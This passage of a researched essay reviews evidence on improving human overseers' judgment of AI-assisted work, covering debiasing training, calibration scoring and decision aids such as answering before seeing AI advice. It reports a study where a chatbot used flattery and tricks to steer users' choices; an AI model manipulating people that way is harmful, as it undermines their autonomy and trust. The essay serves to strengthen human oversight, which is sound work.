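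One study from India had seemed a clear success, with 1,002 participants and a moderate gain in discrimination. However, everyone had seen one set of headlines before the game and another after, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the order for half of them. The average score was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Their leaning toward trust or suspicion didn't change significantly either, so the game does not always make people more suspicious. Each test had only two true headlines, which is a weak basis for measuring reactions to true news.

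A plain warning can have the same drawback as the games. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines. The reminder about tidy code might similarly lower the billing reviewer's trust in both good and bad tidy changes, because it doesn't help her identify the bad ones.

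Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the game doesn't make people better at telling true news from false because it teaches them to spot false news but teaches them little about recognizing true news, and because some of the features it warns against, such as polarizing language, also appear in reputable newspapers. They add that the game teaches explicit rules, whereas people seem to judge headlines largely by intuition, which may be easier to train with examples.

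### Adding feedback, and the designers' reply

Examples with feedback did help. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments by a team that included both of the game's designers. After playing the game, people judged a few more headlines and learned whether they had been right.

The effect is easiest to see in *Harmony Square*, a similar game about a disinformation campaign in a small town. Without feedback, players' ratings of false posts fell by 0.38 points on the seven-point scale and their ratings of true posts fell by 0.36, so the gap between them hardly changed. In the version with feedback, players judged five headlines, two of which were sound. If a player called a sound headline misleading, the game gently corrected them with the message, "sometimes a headline is just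 a headline". In this version, ratings of false posts fell by only 0.19 points while ratings of true posts rose by 0.77, so most of the benefit came from players trusting true news more.

The two laboratory experiments, with 191 and 321 participants, found a benefit a week later on headlines that were not in the feedback exercise. In the first, however, people got praise only for answers near the ends of the scale. Such feedback can widen the gap between average ratings of true and false news by teaching people to give more extreme answers, even if they get no better at telling the two apart. The second experiment partly addressed this by including a group that was told only whether each answer was right or wrong, and that group also did better than people who had played without feedback.

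The other four experiments ran inside the live games. Leder and colleagues used signal detection analysis and found that discrimination improved in all four, significantly in three, by 0.39, 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations. The experiments were not randomized, since players with and without feedback played at different times, and two of the four had no group without feedback. Seabrooke and colleagues call the gains for *Bad News* negligible, which is fair for the 0.06 but rather harsh for the 0.19. Their comparison left out *Harmony Square*, which had the largest gain.

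In their reply, Leder and colleagues also call the critics' warning "hyperbolic". Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had argued that a general loss of belief could be worse than believing some falsehoods, for example if people stopped trusting accurate information about vaccines. But someone who rates a true headline 6 out of 7 instead of 6.5 still believes it, and the side effect can't be very entrenched if a short exercise reverses it.

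The designers' main statistical reply came a year later. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford assesses the dispute as an outsider. He praises the new analysis and says it moved him back toward thinking that the method works, but he is concerned that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious warning signs, pooling them doesn't remove it, and they shouldn't count for 33 times as much as one contrary study. He also points to a 2024 study by another group, which collected its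 own data and found that people became more skeptical but no better at telling true items from false ones.

The pooled result is hard to dismiss, but tests of *Bad News* without feedback from outside the designers' group give little reason to expect the game to improve discrimination. Pfänder and Altay (2025) may provide an independent answer. For *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, they are collecting raw data from many laboratories to compare the change in d′ with the change in c. In mid-2025, they still considered it unclear whether such interventions help people discriminate or just make them more skeptical.

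In their earlier analysis of 67 papers, Pfänder and Altay found that people told true news from false quite well, and when they erred, they more often doubted true news than believed false news. Making such people more suspicious adds to the error they already make more often. Developers who check AI-written code may have the opposite problem, since those in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues left most silent defects in place. The same increase in suspicion could therefore harm the first group and help the second, so an employer needs to measure which way its overseers tend to err before deciding whether to make them more or less suspicious.

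### Calibration and the Brier score

Some overseers give a probability instead of a yes or no. The reviewer might put the chance that a change is flawed at 30%. She is well calibrated if about 30% of the changes she rates at 30% turn out to be flawed, and the same holds for her other probabilities.

A reviewer can be well calibrated without being able to tell flawed changes from sound ones. If one change in five is flawed, a reviewer who answers "20%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but that answer wouldn't help anyone decide which changes to inspect.

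The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in a single number. For each case, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the change was flawed or 0 if it was sound, and square the result. The score is the average over all cases, and lower is better. Here is how three reviewers would do on the same 100 changes, 20 of them flawed:

- The first reviewer answers 20% every time and scores 0.16.
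- The second gives 70% to a group of 20 changes, of which 14 are flawed, and 7.5% to the other 80, of which 6 are flawed. She is calibrated in both groups and scores 0.0975.
- The third sorts the changes into the same two groups but is certain about them, giving 100% and 0%. She scores 0.12.

The third reviewer's score starts at 0.16, which is set by how rare flaws are. Sorting the changes into these two groups takes off 0.0625, and her overconfidence adds back 0.0225. An assistant that only talked her out of this overconfidence would improve her score from 0.12 to 0.0975 without helping her find any more flaws. That would be a real improvement if someone else uses her probabilities to decide what to recheck, but it wouldn't make her better at telling flawed changes from sound ones.

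The Brier score also rewards honesty, so statisticians call it a proper scoring rule. A reviewer who believes the chance of a flaw is 30% gets the best expected score by saying 30%. If her employer scored her on the distance between her answer and the outcome, rather than the squared distance, she would do best by saying 0%.

### Bias, information and noise

A better Brier score doesn't show what has changed in the person's thinking. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that divides forecasting accuracy into three components. Bias is systematic error, such as rating every risk too high. Information is how much of the relevant evidence the forecaster picks up. Noise is variation in her forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

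The paper illustrates the model with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. The right answer for someone who knows nothing about how the coin landed is 0.25. The table adds the average Brier score each kind of forecaster would get.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows only that the coin is fair** | Always 0.25 | 0.19 |
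| **Sees the first toss (information)** | 0 after tails, 0.5 after heads | 0.13 |
| **Thinks heads come up 60% of the time (bias)** | Always 0.36 | 0.20 |
| **Sees an unrelated toss and thinks it counts (noise)** | 0 after tails, 0.5 after heads | 0.25 |

The forecaster who sees the first toss and the one who sees an unrelated toss give the same spread of forecasts, with an average of 0.25. Comparing their forecasts with the outcomes is the only way to tell which forecaster has learned something and which has been misled by the unrelated toss.

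In the full model, an event happens if the sum of all relevant signals, Z\*, is above zero. The forecaster has her own reading of the signals, Z₀, and the three components are defined as follows:

Bias = E[Z₀] − E[Z\*]

Information = Cov(Z₀, Z\*)

Noise = Var(Z₀) − Cov(Z₀, Z\*)

E is the average, Var is the variance, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. In signal detection terms, bias moves a judge's threshold, while more information or less noise improves her discrimination.

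A single forecast isn't enough to separate the components. Someone who gives 70% to an event that doesn't happen may have been biased, distracted by something irrelevant or just unlucky. The model therefore needs forecasts of many events. It also has to assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, because forecasters who knew about them would correct for them, and neither would appear in the data.

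Satopää and colleagues applied the model to four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Three interventions had made forecasts more accurate: training in probabilistic reasoning, working in teams, and identifying the best forecasters and putting them together. Each worked mainly by reducing noise, even the training, which was meant to reduce bias.

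According to Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog summary of the paper, training reduced noise a little and teamwork reduced it a lot. Teamwork also added information to short-range forecasts and reduced bias in long-range ones.

Debiasing training could reduce biases and still show up in the model as noise reduction. The model uses one bias figure for a whole group of forecasters, so it measures bias only when the group leans the same way on average. Confirmation bias often makes optimists too optimistic and pessimists too pessimistic, and in a mixed group much of that would count as noise.

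The distinction matters in practice for overseers because noise is easier to remove than a shared bias. Slides from INSEAD (2023), the business school where Satopää works, recommend combining several people's judgments and running noise audits, in which several people judge the same cases so that their employer can see how much they differ. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and draw out more information.

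When an auditor decides alone whether an alarm is real, no other judgments average out her random errors, so anything that makes her less erratic is valuable. Raters' random errors do limited damage in training, so a bias they share matters more. If they all use the same assistant, that bias may come from the assistant.

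## Debiasing training: what lasts and what transfers

A reviewer who has learned to catch her own mistakes can reach a verdict without an assistant, so a bias in the assistant can't affect it. This only helps if the improvement is still there weeks or months after the training (retention) and extends to tasks unlike those in the training (transfer).

Psychologists long doubted that the effects of debiasing training could last or transfer. Morewedge and colleagues cite some of the reasons. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge, and philosophers trained in logic reverse their preferences between similar moral dilemmas just as other academics do. *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024) quotes Daniel Kahneman's explanation from a 2018 interview. He allowed that long training might help people reason when something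 cues them to, but said that the world doesn't provide cues and that most people forget what they were taught once an argument heats up.

### Inside a training session

Much of the newer evidence comes from computer games that the US intelligence community paid for. In *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a neighbor who has become caught up in a fraud at a drug company. The game targets confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error, which is the tendency to explain what people do by their character rather than their situation. Each of its three levels follows the same steps:

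1. The player makes decisions on thin evidence. Eight of these decisions, spread over the three levels, give her a chance to show confirmation bias.
2. Experts define each bias, explain how to counter it and give examples, such as the intelligence analysts who concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.
3. The player rates how biased she thinks she was. She then sees how biased her decisions actually were, and how she could have avoided it.
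4. She works through practice problems and learns immediately whether she got them right.

The main strategy against confirmation bias is to look for evidence that would prove an idea wrong. In one exercise, a baker uses honey, margarine and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients, and the cake turns out well. To find out whether the honey was responsible, the player should bake the cake again with sugar but keep the margarine and brown flour. The billing reviewer could use the same strategy by trying two partial refunds on the same invoice. She would learn less from a single ordinary refund that worked, because it would probably have worked anyway.

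### Games against videos

In an experiment in Pittsburgh, Morewedge and colleagues compared this game, which took about an hour, with a 30-minute video. The video covered the same biases and strategies but gave viewers no practice or feedback. A second experiment used a new game and video about anchoring, social projection (assuming that others think and feel as you do) and overreliance on representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks).

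Everyone took a bias test before the training, right after it, and again online 8 or 12 weeks later. The score is 0 if none of a person's answers are biased and 100 if all of them are. In all, 481 people finished the laboratory sessions and 388 finished the follow-up.

| | Fall in bias score right after | Fall in bias score at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| **First video** | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
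| **Second game** | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| **Second video** | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

The games did better than the video, although by week 12 the second game's lead was no longer quite significant. The length of play seems to have mattered less. Half of the people assigned to the first game played only its first level, and their overall improvement did not differ significantly from that of people who finished the game.

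Viewers of the first video scored higher than players at recognizing and naming the biases right afterward (69 out of 100 versus 59), but they committed those biases more often. So a reviewer who can define confirmation bias may be no better at resisting it.

The first game taught three varieties of confirmation bias, while the test covered six. Eight weeks later, players were still less biased than before on the three untaught varieties, which Morewedge and colleagues take as a sign that the training generalized. But the improvement held up better on the untaught varieties (0.65 standard deviations) than on the taught ones (0.24), which is hard to explain by the training alone. People may get better at these tests just by retaking them, and the experiments can't rule this out because they had no untrained group.

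A later experiment by Rhodes and colleagues included such a group. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, report that people who had watched an unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later than right after watching it. Some of the apparent benefit of training therefore comes from repeating the test, though the games reduced bias by more than the unrelated video did. In a second experiment by Rhodes's team, none of the games was still more effective after 12 weeks than a video about the same biases.

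Korteling and colleagues also reject the anchoring results because answers to the questions meant to measure anchoring were too inconsistent. This is unfortunate for overseers, since anchoring narrows a reviewer's search when she starts from an AI's comments.

### A test outside the laboratory

All of these people knew that someone was testing them for bias, and Kahneman thought people don't get that sort of cue in real life. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tried to remove the cue. HEC Paris, a French business school, offered graduate students the first game as free training in managerial decision-making. In one of their ordinary courses, the students also had to solve a business case that was not on the syllabus. Different staff ran the game and the case, and nobody mentioned a connection.

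In the case, each student leads a car-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing has a guaranteed cost and racing risks an expensive engine failure, but the story and the payoffs make racing look attractive. The students have two charts, one of past engine failures by temperature and one of races without a failure. Neither chart is conclusive alone, but together they show that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold. The case is modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

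The game sessions ran over 20 days, so some students had played before they saw the case and others hadn't. The analysis covers 290 students who were sure they didn't know the case. Of the 108 who hadn't yet trained, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had.

In the accepted manuscript and their 2024 article, the researchers write that training made students 29% less likely to choose the inferior option. The abstract on the journal's page, under the shorter title *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gives 19%. The manuscript's percentages support the lower figure, since the 13.4-point gap between the groups is 19% of the untrained group's 72.2%. The 29% appears to be an error that was repeated in 2024 after the abstract had been corrected. In absolute terms, training changed the decision of about 13 students in 100, though with groups of this size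 the true number could be from about 2 to 24.

The students picked their own sessions, so the more careful ones may have trained early. Trained students did score slightly higher on a test of cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning one's first answer, although the training game may have caused that. The effect of training remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades. It also remained among the 50 students who trained within a day before or after the case. Of these, 50% of those who had already trained chose to race, compared with 86% of those who had not.

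I think using a single case is a bigger problem than self-selection. The right answer in that case was to withdraw, so the result would have looked the same if the game had just made students more cautious about everything. Sellier and colleagues considered this possibility and found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that the effect of training was still (barely) significant after adjusting for confidence. Confidence is a poor stand-in for caution, though, because a cautious person can be very sure that she should withdraw.

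In their written justifications, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07 for untrained students), but not significantly more arguments against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, the evidence that mattered. Training may have made them more reluctant to race without making them better at telling when racing was a mistake (in signal detection terms, a shift in threshold without a gain in discrimination). A second case, in which racing was the right choice, would have helped to separate these two effects.

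The study also provides weaker evidence for retention than for transfer. Most of the trained students had played the game within the previous 11 days. Among the 57 who had played it 43 to 52 days earlier, 63% raced. That is not significantly worse than the 57% among recent players, but in groups this small, it isn't clearly better than the 72% among untrained students either.

### Two reviews

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that measured the effects of debiasing training after at least two weeks, or on realistic tasks unlike the training. Of 52 articles, 12 qualified, and the experiment at HEC Paris was the only one that met their standard for transfer. Eleven of the 12 tested games or videos, mostly on the same few biases, and none followed people for more than 12 weeks. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to expect the training to help much with real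 decisions.

They also suspect that trainees learn a "trick." The game teaches people to look for evidence against a hypothesis, which is what the racing case rewards. Someone who has learned the trick may still interpret and remember evidence in ways that favor what she already believes. That describes the limits of the result fairly, but a trick might be enough for some overseers. A code reviewer who always ran the case most likely to break a change would probably catch the refund error, whatever her other habits, though she would have to remember to do it without being prompted.

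The 19% is the relative fall in the share of students who chose to race. Korteling and colleagues misread it as the share who showed transfer, and one of their arguments is that this number is low. Their skepticism doesn't depend on the error, since the absolute fall of 13 percentage points is even smaller.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials of debiasing training in education, with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 studies that compared how often trained and untrained students committed biases, the average effect was g = 0.26.

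Here g is the gap between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.26 means that the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% without training. If you picked one trained and one untrained student at random, the trained one would be less biased about 57% of the time, so the effect is real but easy to miss in any one person.

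By a standard conversion, the difference in racing decisions at HEC Paris is about 0.33, close to this average. Most of the students also filled in questionnaires on the other two biases from the game, where the gaps were larger (0.53 and 0.63). The comparison is rough because the biases differ, but it fits the idea that training helps less on a realistic decision than on a test that resembles the lessons.

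Even 0.26 may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every study as having an unclear or high risk of bias (here, flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result). They also saw some risk that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

The review and the game experiments differ on which biases training can reduce. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an informal account of the review by two of its authors, says that confirmation bias was "almost impossible to budge". The review lists representativeness among the biases that are hard to reduce. Yet Morewedge and colleagues reported large and lasting reductions in both. This may be partly because their figures compare people with their own earlier scores, so they include the benefit of repeating a test. Or the games may be better than most of the courses in the review, whose authors also found that games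 worked better than lectures.

### A longer course, and working professionals

Most of this training lasted an hour or two, but *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) studied a semester-long university course. Its teachers introduced each rule with an easy case. To teach students not to infer causes from correlations alone, they described someone who eats a candy bar, develops acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Students readily saw the mistake and committed to the rule, which they memorized as a rhyme: "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls".

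For the rest of the semester, the teachers mixed in harder cases where a rule was easy to overlook, such as an argument about whether capital punishment works. If a student broke the rule, the teachers pointed out that the case resembled the easy one and let her resolve the inconsistency herself.

Bishop and colleagues compared these students with others taking different philosophy classes, 397 people in total. The course reduced four of the five biases it targeted by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the gains remained 16 months later on questions the students hadn't seen. It did not reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of luck must even out. All five rules forbid drawing some conclusion too quickly, so a student who had become suspicious of every argument might also have scored well. Bishop and colleagues therefore added checks for general skepticism, which an earlier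 study of theirs had lacked. But students chose their own classes, and the final test used survey questions rather than decisions in their own lives.

There is less evidence on people whose job is to make judgments. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained analysts who contribute to one European country's official assessment of risks such as floods and terrorism. They recruited more than half of these analysts, along with master's students in related subjects. The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a short lecture and a group discussion of the racing case that Sellier and colleagues had used as their hidden test. Questionnaires were completed before and after the training by 56 analysts and 116 students.

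Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterward, on questions about national risks and on general ones. The analysts improved about as much as the students, so the training didn't work only on novices. But the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions, and the second questionnaire came straight after the training. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may again have come from repeating the test.

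Heerma van Voss and colleagues also found that people whose bias blind spot shrank were no more likely than others to show a drop in confirmation bias. Persuading an overseer that she is biased may therefore do little to reduce her bias.

The Good Judgment Project measured how training affected forecasting accuracy instead of scores on a bias test. The project was a team of researchers and volunteer forecasters in the geopolitical tournaments that Satopää and colleagues later analyzed. It randomly assigned some volunteers to a course in probabilistic reasoning that took less than an hour, then scored their forecasts of real events over the following months. In each of four years, trained forecasters had Brier scores, a measure of forecast error, that were 6% to 11% lower than those of untrained forecasters.

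Most of that gain came from lower noise, so a bias questionnaire could have missed it. An employer who wants better verdicts should therefore measure the quality of the verdicts.

### What an AI tutor could supply

An AI tutor could provide most of what seems to make training work. It could write practice reviews in the reviewer's own programming language, comment on each answer immediately and choose the next exercise based on what she had missed. It could also return to old lessons over several months, as the teachers in the critical thinking course did, and easily vary the problems and the biases they cover. Sellier and colleagues suggest that practice on different kinds of problems may help training transfer, and according to the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), Swaryandini's team found that courses covering a range of biases helped students most.

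A tutor could use something simpler than a detective game. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a short online session in which people answer three questions that each tend to trigger a bias, get feedback with an explanation, and then write down what they have learned. The session improved their scores on a reasoning test that followed. *Adieu Bias* reports that after brief explanations of three classic reasoning problems, most people could solve similar ones, often with their first intuitive answer. That improvement would help a reviewer in a hurry if it lasted, but the participants took the test in the same session as the training, so the result doesn't show whether it does.

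A language model can't guarantee that its feedback is right. A company could get around this by building exercises from old changes whose defects it has since found and fixed, or by planting defects itself. If the tutor instead marked the reviewer's answers against its own, she would learn to agree with it, and her growing agreement would look like progress. She would also need practice on changes without defects, just as players of the false-news games needed feedback on true headlines.

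The method that Bishop and colleagues describe is particularly appealing for overseers because the tutor would hold the reviewer to a rule she had already accepted, which seems more respectful than telling her that she is biased. But people may accept rules too easily. Bishop and colleagues have taught thousands of students, and none has ever publicly refused to commit to one of the rules. A tutor with well-chosen easy cases might get a reviewer to accept a bad rule just as readily, for example that code from a certain AI system rarely needs a second look.

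None of the experiments described here used an AI tutor or had people check an AI system's work. The experiment with risk analysts comes closest because they were professionals answering questions about their own field, but they answered on questionnaires. In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign some reviewers to the training. Months later, they would hide changes already established as flawed or sound among the ordinary work of both groups. The tutor would be unavailable, to show what reviewers can do without it, and the researchers would compare d′ and c between the groups.

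Asking reviewers whether the training had helped would not be enough. Aczel, Bago and colleagues taught people to spot statistical biases by drawing analogies between situations (*Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, 2015). Four weeks later, 58% said they had decided something differently because of the training. The group's combined score on those biases had improved slightly, but no single bias showed a significant change.

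Such a trial would need about 230 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the tutor's effect, if that effect matched the 0.26 in Swaryandini and colleagues' review, so several companies might have to run it together.

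## Help at the moment of decision

Training helps the billing reviewer only if she remembers it when a tidy but broken change arrives, but an aid that appears while she is deciding doesn't depend on her memory. Researchers have tested checklists, prompts to consider the opposite, steps that make people answer before they see the AI's answer, and changes to the way a choice looks.

Nobody knows which of these works best. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias. Some interventions tried to change how people think and others changed how the choice was set up, but no experiment compared the two approaches.

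### Considering the opposite

Francis Bacon noticed that people neglect possibilities at odds with what they currently believe. If this neglect causes bias, making people think about such possibilities should reduce it. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this with two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more prominent. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

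The bias blind spot may explain the difference. A reviewer who thinks she is already fair sees nothing to change when she is told to be fair, but she has a specific task when she is asked to suppose that the refund code gives some customer the wrong balance and to work out how that could happen.

The method also works against anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer had experts list arguments against a number they had just seen, and the number then had less influence on their estimates. According to Fasolo and colleagues, it has also corrected anchoring in evaluations of employees' performance.

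A prompt to consider objections depends on the person being able to think of good ones. A reviewer who doesn't know how refunds interact may think of two weak objections, dismiss them and approve the change with more confidence than before. An assistant could supply a better objection, or argue both sides, but then she relies on the arguments it chooses. The prompt also needs to appear before both approvals and rejections, or it may only make her more suspicious.

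### Checklists

A checklist puts such prompts in writing. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists, along with pauses before a diagnosis and rules that require an alternative hypothesis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) calls these "cognitive forcing functions", interventions that interrupt quick, intuitive judgment so that people think analytically.

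The evidence from medicine is discouraging. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomized online trial in which medical professionals solved cases designed to trigger biases. The tool did not reduce their error rate, although doctors who tried it in interviews thought it helped. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on designs meant to prevent anchoring, cites an earlier controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues, *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*.

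A likely weakness of checklists is that people can tick a general item, such as "I have considered unusual cases", without considering any. A specific item, such as "I have run two partial refunds on one invoice", would require the reviewer to do more, but someone has to foresee the problem with partial refunds to put it on the list.

### Answering before the AI does

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested forcing functions on 199 people who had help from a simulated AI. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. The AI made suggestions and explained them, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the cases.

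Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others saw it only after answering on their own, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. Its last row can be calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All cases** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **AI wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
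| **AI right** | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, the obstacles more than tripled the share of right answers, though people still did much worse than those who had no AI. When the AI was right, people with an obstacle followed it a little less often. The two effects canceled out, so overall accuracy barely changed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also criticizes such obstacles for reducing reliance on correct as well as incorrect advice.

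That criticism is fair, but people did become more discriminating about the AI's advice. Those who saw the advice immediately picked the AI's ingredient about 72% of the time when it was right and 64% when it was wrong, a gap of 8 points. For those who faced an obstacle, the figures were about 67% and 48%, a gap of 19 points.

If people behaved the same way however accurate the AI was, an obstacle would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. With a more reliable AI, an obstacle would lower overall accuracy slightly, but it might still be worthwhile for an overseer whose main job is to catch the AI's errors. The three obstacles did not differ significantly, so these results are no reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds.

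People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers (right ingredient and best replacement) rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be chance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a similar pattern for AI systems that give an explanation without a recommendation. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, a researcher named Riva suggests that professionals in fields such as medicine and law may tolerate friction that ordinary users would not. A company can also require reviewers to give a first answer, but a hurried reviewer may still not take it seriously.

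A newer study, *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), found a larger benefit, but in easier conditions. Its 130 participants tried two famous puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. Those without AI got 33% right, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%, and those invited to answer alone before getting access to ChatGPT got 67%. Only 38% of the last group's first answers were right, so most of their gain came after they got access to ChatGPT, which they consulted about twice as often as the group that had it from the start.

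ChatGPT's answers were always correct in this experiment, so consulting it more could only help. The result shows that answering first can make people more interested in the AI's answer, perhaps because they want to know whether it agrees. It doesn't show that they would notice a bad answer. Hussein Keke and colleagues also describe a theory that people who detect a conflict may either rethink their first answer or work to defend it.

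Having people answer before they see the AI's answer doesn't remove its influence either. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts made an estimate alone, then saw the AI's and could revise their own. On average they moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate, whether that made theirs better or worse, and its influence was stronger under time pressure. The hurried code reviewer may likewise record a sound first verdict and then abandon it after seeing the AI's.

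### Changing the presentation

An employer can also change what the reviewer sees without trying to change how she thinks. These changes are nudges, so they can raise the question of manipulation even when they work.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* compared two ways of wording advice from a biased AI. In the experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in mental health crises. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When the AI recommended a response, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it only attached a descriptive flag to the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. This suggests that the reviewer's assistant should write "this function handles refunds one at a time" rather than "approve". But if descriptions influence people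 less in general, they may also weaken good advice.

Cognitive forcing may not reduce the effect of a biased AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, also on mental health emergencies, in which it failed to do so.

*AI Watchdog* tested warnings in an experiment where 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other tricks to steer them. Participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations without any protection and 53.7% when a warning appeared beside the suspicious messages. Those who also had to write a reply to the warning followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other results, although a modest benefit from the extra effort could easily go undetected in groups of 30. People who saw the plain warning were no more likely to flag the chatbot's tricks, so they may have just become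 warier of the chatbot. The experiment measured only whether people followed bad recommendations, so it can't show whether they would also have resisted good ones.

Defaults are another part of presentation. Search engines, for example, increasingly put an AI answer above the results whether or not users ask for one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that seeing AI advice makes people less likely to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. Higher stakes made people more willing to override the AI, but they still said "I don't know" less often than without the advice. That is a problem for oversight, since an auditor's "I don't know" could prompt a colleague to take a second look.

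Fasolo and colleagues point out that rearranging a choice requires someone to identify the less biased option in advance. That is feasible when a company wants its staff to enroll in a pension plan, but much harder in code review, because if someone already knew which changes were flawed, the company wouldn't need the reviewer. A default of "reject" would probably just lower her threshold for rejecting changes.

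### The Behavioural Insights Team's experiment

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as the British government's "nudge unit", compared several kinds of AI help in an August 2025 experiment. BIT randomly assigned 3,793 adults in the UK and the US to four groups (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025).

One group had no AI. A second could click to chat with "Pip", a version of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 that had the text of each question. BIT calls the third group "Shown LLM", but its members had to send Pip at least one message before they could answer. The fourth group also had to message Pip first, but their Pip had instructions to ask questions that encourage reflection rather than give answers. One of its suggested questions was "What are we assuming is true here from the start?"

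Four of the scenarios targeted well-known biases. Each had two versions, and the size of the bias was the gap between the answers of people who saw one version and those who saw the other:

- **Sunk costs.** A club has booked a hotel room for a meeting, and then a library offers a better room for free. The club has already paid either $300 or a $30 deposit, neither refundable. The money is gone either way, so it shouldn't affect the choice.
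- **Outcome bias.** A taxi driver takes the route that makes drivers late 11% of the time instead of the one that makes them late 15% of the time. The passenger either catches the flight or misses it. The driver then chooses a route for the next trip.
- **Anchoring.** People say whether more or fewer than 100 babies, or 50,000, are born in the US each day, knowing that the number is random. Then they estimate the true figure, which is about 9,900.
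- **Decoy effect.** A magazine offers an online subscription for $59 and a print and online subscription for $125. Half the participants also see a print-only subscription for $125, which is obviously worse than the bundle and is there to make the bundle look good.

In the fifth scenario, the trolley problem, people judged whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by shoving a man off a bridge.

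The table gives the gaps for each group. For the decoy, the gap is how much the share of people choosing the cheap subscription fell. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without AI.

| | No AI | Click for AI | AI shown | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk costs** | 29 points | 23 | 16\* | 24 |
| **Outcome bias** | 32 points | 26 | 10\* | 25 |
| **Anchoring (median estimate)** | 24,000 births | 10,000\* | 2,000\* | 20,000 |
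| **Decoy effect** | 10 points | 18\* | 30\* | 17 |
| **Trolley problem** | 71 points | 66 | 67 | 56\* |

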